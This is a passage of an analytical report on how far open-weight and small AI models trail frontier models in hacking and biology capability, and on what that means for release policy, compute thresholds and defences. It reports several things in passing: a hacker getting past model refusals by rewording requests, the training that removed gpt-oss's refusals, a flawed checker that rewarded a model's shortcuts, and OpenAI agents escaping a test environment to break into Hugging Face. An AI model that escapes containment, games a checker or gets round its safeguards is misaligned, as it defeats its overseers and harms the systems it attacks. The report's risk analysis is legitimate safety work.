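The full training raised the score by 57.2 points. Training without the security material raised it by 47.7 points, or five-sixths as much. The security material may have contributed somewhat more than the remaining sixth, because differences between scores shrink near 100%. Measured in log-odds of success, the gain without it was about three-quarters of the full gain.

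Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from general training in coding and agent tasks. This agrees with AISI's suggestion, quoted in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, that hacking skill may be a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

The test appears to be small, which is a reason for caution. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), which is very unlikely unless the number of tasks is 21 or a multiple of it. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after the material was removed, a difference that chance could easily produce.

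Both versions also started from Kimi K3, an already trained model. The company removed the material only from the later training, so the released model could still use whatever security knowledge Kimi K3 had. A model that had never seen such material might do much worse. The experiment shows that late removal has a limited effect, but it does not show how much hacking ability a model could gain from coding and mathematics alone.

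### Models that fit on one graphics card

GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which at four bits per parameter would fill the memory of twelve of the best consumer graphics cards. Kimi K3 is almost four times as large. So none of the lags above applies to someone with a single card.

One first-hand test includes two models small enough to run at home. raesene (2026), in *Pentest Tests*, set up six scenarios with a deliberately misconfigured Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that share the work of running programs. The model had 15 minutes to obtain a secret key. Both small models ran locally, and the table compares them with some of the others:

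| Model | Genuine successes out of 6 | Points out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 29 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, local | 4 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 31B, local | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved as many scenarios as GLM-5.2, which is about 20 times its size. Gemma 4 31B solved only one. The Qwen model also clearly beat Gemma on the software tasks. This similarity makes some sense if hacking skill comes from general coding and agent skills.

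Six scenarios are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. For a model that solves four of the six, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 22% to 96%. All six also involve the same kind of software and setup mistake, so they don't show whether the Qwen model could get through a network like The Last Ones.

The ranking of the large models is another reason for doubt. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved one scenario, although AISI found it close to Opus 4.5 on short tasks. GPT-5.5 scored zero because OpenAI's content filter blocked every attempt. The scores reflect speed and refusals as well as ability, so a small model that never refuses can outrank a much stronger one that does.

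Automatic checking also failed several times. The checker marked one scenario as solved although the Qwen model had run no commands, because the model had opened a file containing the text the checker was looking for. In another scenario, the model took a shortcut around the intended problem. raesene counted neither as a genuine success, but training with such a checker would have rewarded both.

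Neither raesene's list nor the 2026 AISI and CAISI results described above include the small reasoning models of early 2025, so they can't show whether copying DeepSeek-R1's reasoning made a 32B model better at hacking as well as at mathematics. The closest comparison is OpenAI's test of its first two reasoning models, in which o1-mini solved fewer capture-the-flag challenges than o1-preview although it was better at competitive programming.

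## Tests and trials in biology and chemistry

A program can check an exploit by running it, but checking a laboratory protocol takes equipment, materials and days or weeks of work. Developers therefore have no easy way to generate automatic rewards for training models in practical biology, and researchers have no easy way to test the models. Most researchers use written questions, which provide the least direct evidence about real harm. Computer tasks provide more direct evidence, and planning exercises with human participants provide more direct evidence still. One large trial took place in a working laboratory.

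DeepSeek-AI warned in its R1 paper that users can get around the model's safeguards, and that better reasoning makes the resulting harmful plans more feasible. Tests in biology and chemistry only partly support this warning, and almost all of them use models too large for a consumer graphics card.

### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, covers practical problems in virus laboratories, such as finding out why an experiment failed. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to pick all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed at most about one time in 16.

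Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models, including the company's own Beam, on the text-only part of VCT and three related tests. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 107 | 21.1 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31 | 61.0 (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
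| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |

Only one of the 13 models, Meta's Muse Glimmer with 30 billion parameters, fits on a consumer graphics card. No model scored below 48.3 on the pathogen test or 43.2 on the molecular biology test, so Muse Glimmer also beat the expert reference on both. The models' rankings are less meaningful than their lead over the experts, because with 107 questions the standard error is almost 5 points. GLM-5.2's lead over Kimi K3 on VCT (56.4 to 50.5) could therefore be luck.

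The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) uses four-option multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that is related to dangerous work but safe to publish. On its 408 chemistry questions, the 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Reflection AI did not let the models reason before answering. A program took the letter from A to D with the highest probability of being the next token, so the scores show what a model can recall in a single pass.

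WMDP's biology questions are easier to guess than their multiple-choice format suggests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so a model that scores 50% may know very little biology.

A tester would have to give the same small model these questions with and without long reasoning to isolate what it adds, but Reflection AI ran the four SecureBio tests only at each model's highest reasoning effort. Indirect evidence suggests that reasoning helps most with problems a model can work out. For example, the models that Huan and colleagues trained only on mathematics improved on GPQA Diamond but hardly at all on medical questions.

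Benchmark scores can understate a model's ability when it formats its answers incorrectly. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models on a chemistry benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-0528 often failed to write its answer in the requested format, and its score improved once the researchers used a program to extract the answers from its output.

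### Refusals and ability in GLM-5.2

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology and hacking tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas. It refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. "A few months" is too vague to tell whether the lag in biology differs from the four months that CAISI and AISI found in hacking.

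CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models did, but many more than the US models, and in greater detail. Graders checked whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A model that gave wrong instructions could therefore score as well as an accurate one, so the result is evidence only about safeguards.

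CAISI graded answers for correctness on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 83.0 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 trailed by much less than it did in hacking, but the problems are academic and have no particular connection to weapons.

A capable model can still refuse dangerous requests. In Reflection AI's tests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of 398 high-risk biology requests, more than any of the other 12 models. Ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or fewer. But anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing, as OpenAI showed with one of its own models.

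### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They tested only the 120-billion-parameter version, not the 20-billion-parameter version, which fits on a consumer graphics card.

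Researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its GPQA performance. The researchers also trained it on biology questions and faulty protocols, and let it use a web browser while reasoning.

The results depend on the comparison:

- **Against o3:** The modified gpt-oss was one point better on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written protocols leave out, and worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. Averaged over four SecureBio tests, the two were about equal.
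- **Against other open models:** It was generally the strongest, but often by little. On the SecureBio tests it beat DeepSeek-R1-0528 with browsing by about 3 to 5 points.
- **Against human experts:** It still fell short at finding mistakes in protocols, although the team had built training data specifically for this.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach the company's "High" level in biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it allowed the company to release its own model.

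Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training. DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 might have improved just as much, so the study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them and understates what an attacker could already do with open models in mid-2025.

Wallace and colleagues tried using more computation per question by taking a vote over many answers, a method that had raised small models' scores in mathematics. It did not improve accuracy on the tacit-knowledge test or on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Voting can't help much if the model doesn't know the fact in question, because most of its attempts will be wrong.

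### Novices with a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measures how much language models help beginners, rather than how well the models do on their own. It compares novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks done entirely on a computer. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 4.16 times as high with the models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

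The benefit varied by task. On a DNA-design exercise, novices with models averaged 0.778 out of 1, and those without averaged 0.167. On long-form virology questions, novices with models did no better, averaging 0.534 compared with 0.582 for those without.

Models can do much of the DNA-design work alone. In Reflection AI's tests, 11 of the 13 open models solved all ten DNA-design problems at least once in three tries. A novice with such a model may only need to give it the task and copy the result. The designs were checked only by computer, so one that passed might still fail in a laboratory.

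Reflection AI ran a planning exercise with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Nobody carried out any of the plans. An expert scored them against 14 criteria, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one participant, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

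The exercise had no group working without AI, so it can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It showed that most novices failed with either model. The one high score could mean that the participant was unusually able, or that the model helps a few people a great deal.

### Novices in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory over eight weeks. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions.

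The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence of tasks. Participants received goals but no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

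Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

#### What the result can exclude

The data are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate with model access to a rate 2.6 times that without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.1. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.3. Both ratios lie inside the interval, so the trial doesn't rule out the relative benefit that people expected.

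It does rule out the absolute success rates they expected. With 4 successes among 77 people, the 95% interval for the true rate extends only to about 13%, so most novices in these conditions would fail even with the best models of the time.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A trial like this would find a significant difference about 36% of the time if models doubled the odds of completing the sequence, and 73% of the time if they tripled them. On computer tasks, the help novices received roughly tripled their accuracy and more than quadrupled their odds of success. A trial like this would usually detect an effect that large, so the help probably did not carry over in full.

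#### Signs of a smaller benefit

The group with models did better on most of the other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

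After the trial, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind to 1.4 times the rate without it (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. But the team chose this analysis after the planned one turned out to be too weak, so its results deserve less trust.

Participants who used the models more were not more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them, which is hard to explain in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models helped them less, while those without access came to think models would have helped them more.

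#### Later models and smaller ones

The participants could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last week. The companies had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

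Models have improved a great deal since then, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because an attacker could add specialised tools. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, two steps that would make a real project harder.

All the models used in the trial were large and closed. A small open model of mid-2025 would probably have helped no more than they did. Small models have since come close to o3 on Epoch AI's index, but it would still be risky to apply the trial's result to them, because an index score doesn't measure whether a model can assess a photograph of a cell culture or name the right reagent from memory.

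### Removing biology from the training data

To find out how much depends on stored knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, small enough to run on almost any gaming graphics card. They trained one on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, and it scored about 50% on the public WMDP biology questions. They trained others on the same amount of text, filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

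The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed a little over 8% of the documents in the main training phase. It was designed to remove more than necessary, so most of the lost text was probably harmless. The filtered models still did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, with no clear loss outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also removed WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each possible answer separately, so a model couldn't compare the options. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

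The gap persisted even after the researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics. When developers instead try to suppress knowledge in a finished model, a few hundred steps of further training can usually restore it.

But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, whereas Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget of at least a million dollars. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out about 40 billion tokens, and the attack put back less than 1% of that amount. An attacker with a larger budget could put back much more.

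Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove from reasoning models after training, because it can appear in the chain of thought as well as in the answer. The method in *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) suppresses it in both. It also trains the model on mathematical solutions from LIMO to preserve its general reasoning while removing the biology knowledge.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that removing only some of the biology data from a model's training may do little to reduce its performance in biology. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but not when training o4-mini. The two models still performed similarly on biology tests once OpenAI had removed their refusals. One likely reason is that many facts appear in more than one document, so a model can still learn them from half the data.

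### Can reasoning and documents make up for missing knowledge?

The filtering experiments support the compression-coverage hypothesis's prediction that missing knowledge limits small models. Longer reasoning can't supply isolated facts that a model never learned.

Documents can supply many of the facts a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave models each question with its abstract. Models trained on filtered data then did well, though they had only 6.9 billion parameters and no training in long reasoning. A safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous topics stopped the models from using the abstracts this way, but no safeguard they tested held up when the models were both trained further and given documents.

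However, the abstracts made the test easy. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions so that a layperson could answer them with the abstract in hand, and they had already found the right abstract for each one. They also point out that someone with a search engine could read the same documents without a model, which would limit how much the model adds.

That objection is weaker for people who can't understand what they find. In the computer-task study, novices without models had the internet and still got only about 5% right. Novices with models evidently got something that search alone did not provide, either explanations of the material or additional knowledge. A small model with documents could explain them, but it would have less knowledge of its own to add.

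The low success rate in the laboratory trial only partly supports the view, held by some, that the real barrier is hands-on skill and that no text can remove it. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. DNA assembly proved much harder, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for it. Participants who had access to models placed their first orders sooner, but they ordered the correct materials about as often as those who did not.

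So a lack of exact knowledge may have held these novices back as much as a lack of manual skill, even with the largest models available. A small model could copy a sequence correctly from a database, but it would first have to identify which sequence the task required, and a novice would be unlikely to notice if it chose the wrong one.

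## What the lag means for precautions taken only at the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out. No company can enforce such a rule on downloaded copies of an open model, so its value depends on how soon an open model can do the same things. The argument that it only buys time has four premises:

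1. The harm a model can help someone do depends on its absolute level of capability, whether or not better models exist.
2. The leading closed companies reach each dangerous level first.
3. Open models reach the same level some months later.
4. Nobody can recall weights after their release.

If all four are true, caution at the leading companies postpones access to dangerous capabilities but does not prevent it.

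### Old models against newer defences

A model can still do harm after a better one comes out. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), a newsletter on the security site Lawfare, describes a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker had little skill, gave Claude vague instructions and edited a CV on the server that launched the attacks. Neither model was still at the frontier when security researchers described the case in June 2026. Uren concludes that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model.

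One objection is that defenders get better tools too. If a software company runs the newest model over its own code and fixes the flaws it finds, an attacker with an older model may have nothing left to exploit. The danger would then depend on how far the attacker's model trails the defender's, and a lag of several months would be good protection.

That works only where people install the fixes. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from the US developer of the Inkling models, calls the balance between attack and defence uncertain, partly because attackers could move quickly against large numbers of unpatched systems. The objection is weaker still in biology, because new vaccines reach people far more slowly than software updates reach computers. A model's absolute capability therefore matters more in biology than in hacking.

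### Who gets there first

AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, and the most capable models in its tests have consistently been closed. Open models have led on single benchmarks, however. In Z.ai's own tests, for instance, GLM-5.3 beat the leading closed models at finding known flaws. If an open model is the first to acquire a dangerous skill, defenders get no advance warning.

The lag of four to seven months in hacking also describes only the past. Some people think the newest and largest systems remain the most dangerous, and exploit development is their best example. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm about open models may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of ExploitBench. The article also describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that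 hosts open models. Those agents ran on a closed company's models, under its supervision.

The newest systems can be the most dangerous even as more systems reach the level of danger that earlier ones posed. A month after Kimi K3, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 57.2 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The advances made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings. By the time of GLM-5.3's result, the best closed models had reached 78, so GLM-5.3 was far behind the frontier but close to a level that had caused alarm four months earlier. The comparison is rough because different organisations ran the tests and the score includes credit for incomplete attacks.

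People with a single graphics card have to wait longer, because small models trail the frontier by more than the best open models do.

### Copies that nobody controls

AISI points out that when a company publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up its power to ban users or repair weak safeguards. Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3* lists 410,000 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions. A government could order websites to delete the model, which would make it harder for new users to find but would not affect copies already downloaded.

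Large models offer one remaining point of control. Most users of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro have to rent hardware, and the company renting it out could refuse them. A model with 27 billion parameters can run on a home computer, where this control doesn't apply.

It would also require the rental company to recognise misuse, which is hard even for the model's own developer. The hacker in Uren's account claimed to be an authorised tester. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past each refusal by rewording the request more politely. Precautions at the frontier can therefore fail before any open model catches up, which the four premises don't account for.

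### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Uren considers trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. Both expect the capability to spread and want better defences, but they disagree on whether restricting access in the meantime accomplishes much.

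Preparation time runs from the day defenders get access to a capability until the day attackers can use an adequate substitute. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave a small group of trusted organisations early access. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If GLM-5.3 was an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview, those organisations had about twenty weeks to prepare, and everyone else had less than three months, because Anthropic did not release the related Claude Fable 5 to the public until June.

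Twenty weeks is enough to find and repair many flaws in widely used software, but probably not to replace old equipment in hospitals or factories. Uren's argument is strongest for organisations like these, which would remain vulnerable even if the lag doubled.

Uren advises preparing for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. The small models of December 2026 are well short of that. Uren also thinks the hacker could have done the same work with Qwen 3.6, which runs locally. The small Kubernetes test described earlier gives this claim some support, but only for one kind of software.

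Restrictions can hinder defenders as well. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated the breach by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on US frontier models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Defenders have to examine malicious code, which makes their requests hard for an automatic filter to distinguish from an attacker's.

Open weights have other benefits too. AISI notes that organisations can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change. Thinking Machines adds that open models prevent a few companies from becoming the only ones with the expertise to build and govern AI. Open weights also help safety researchers, who relied largely on them to learn how easily people can strip out a model's refusals.

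Withholding weights indefinitely would eliminate nearly all of this benefit, but a short delay would reduce it only slightly, since a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers can usually wait another month for a better model.

### What training computation reveals

Lawmakers have tried to identify the most dangerous models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it publishes the weights. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, and the Act's 2026 amendments mainly postponed the separate rules for high-risk applications, as European Parliament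 Research's *AI Act* sets out.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the statute SB 53, puts it at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

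#### The s1 model against the thresholds

A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. It performs about four more per parameter to calculate how to correct the parameters.

Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32.5-billion-parameter model that the s1 team started from, this gives

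6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴

The s1 fine-tuning took 6.9 chip-hours. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total was

6.9 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10¹⁹

Fine-tuning increased the model's training computation by about one part in 350,000, while its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0. The total computation is about 35% of the EU threshold and 3.5% of California's.

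The EU has a separate rule for people who modify someone else's model. In the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The law firm Freshfields adds that modifiers who can't estimate the original figure should use a third of 10²³ for ordinary general-purpose models, or a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. For three reasoning models, on the same assumption about chip speed, this gives:

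| Reasoning model | Chip-hours of added training | Operations | One-third limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 6.9 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.0009% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 3,900 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²² | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 19% |

The VibeThinker row uses the fallback limit. The R1 row treats DeepSeek as if it had modified another company's model, and its chip-hours are the $294,000 training cost divided by $2 an hour. The last two figures are probably too high, since chips work less efficiently when a model generates text for reinforcement learning, but all three are well below the limit anyway. The s1 team could have repeated its training more than 100,000 times before reaching it.

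SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have set a fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, according to the California Assembly's analysis. That is as much compute as three million s1 runs.

#### Same size, different ability

Parameter counts are no better as a guide. DeepSeek-R1 has twenty times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than for the Qwen model. Neither parameter count nor training computation indicates that DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason at length and Qwen2.5-32B had not.

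GLM-5.3 is a more recent example. It has the same base model and 753 billion parameters as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym within two hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 29. Z.ai says hacking ability grew faster than it had expected.

Training thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses while answering, although a larger token budget can greatly improve its hacking results.

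#### What the thresholds are for

Supporters of thresholds can reply that thresholds are meant to identify the few companies likely to produce something new. They weren't designed to catch s1-32B, and nothing suggests that s1-32B was dangerous. Training computation roughly predicts ability, and a company can estimate that computation before training begins, whereas it can't run a capability test until it has a model. A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide who has to run the tests.

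That reply works for new dangers but not for old ones that have become cheaper to produce. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. But because the most advanced models keep improving, a small model that matches the frontier of two years earlier might not qualify, however dangerous that frontier was, unless the small model's impact was large enough.

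Keeping the threshold fixed causes a different problem, because more models cross it over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ operations in its data. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These counts exclude models made by further training existing ones, so DeepSeek-R1 and its base model would count as one. A regulator can raise the threshold to keep the list short, but the list would then omit models at a compute level that once caused concern.

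*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year from January 2027, according to PolicyRisk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choice will matter outside the state too.

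### Testing before release

Testing what a model can do avoids these proxies. Before publishing the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines trained versions that comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking, biology and chemistry tasks. Four outside organisations also looked for dangerous behaviour. The company concluded that its models would add no material risk beyond that of existing open models.

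A series of releases can satisfy this standard while the danger grows. If every new model is 5% more capable than the best open model before it, each step may look immaterial, but fifteen steps double the capability (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Thinking Machines acknowledges that matching existing models is not sufficient, and says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. A fixed limit on model capabilities would prevent this gradual increase, though someone would have to decide where to set it.

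Tests also measure only what a model can do with the methods known at the time. When Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024, no one had published a recipe for turning it into a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek published one four months later, when people had already downloaded the weights. Someone who releases a base model therefore has to leave a safety margin for training methods that don't exist yet.

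Most of this responsibility falls on the developers of large open models and base models, because later steps such as fine-tuning are too cheap to supervise. Thorough safety testing of s1-32B would have cost many times more than its fine-tuning.

### Delayed release

Some developers now release models in stages. Thinking Machines describes starting with access for a few vetted users, then moving to monitored public access and possibly to open weights. In between, customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers, which gives them much of the benefit of open weights while still letting the company cut off anyone who misuses the model.

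The delays so far have been short:

- **Inkling-Small:** Thinking Machines previewed it on 15 July 2026 and promised the weights after testing, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates the open release to 30 July.
- **GLM-5.3:** In August, Z.ai postponed the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access first.
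- **Inkling 2 Small:** Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced the model on 5 November with closed weights, and planned to publish them a week later, after outside testing.

None of these models fits on one consumer card. Even Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, enough to fill ten.

A two-week delay gives testers time to find a serious problem, but it adds only 7 to 12% to a lag of four to seven months, so it helps defenders less than the lag itself does. Z.ai admits that it can't control what people do with GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. A longer delay would help more if no competitor published an equally capable model in the meantime. No company can guarantee that alone, and a company that waits loses users to competitors that publish sooner.

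### Stronger defences

Better defences work against every model, including those already on private computers. Z.ai reports that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Thinking Machines wants to give vetted defenders early access, much as researchers tell a software company about a flaw before publishing it. Small open models can also help defenders, since a company can run one on confidential code without sending the code to anyone.

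After flaws are found, maintainers have to write and test fixes, and thousands of organisations have to install them. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that update slowly may face more danger until they install it.

In biology, the nearest equivalent is to leave hazardous knowledge out of the model. Thinking Machines considers this promising because much of that knowledge comes from particular documents, and the filtering experiments described earlier support the approach for small models. But filtering protects only against models whose developers choose to filter, and it does nothing about models people have already downloaded.
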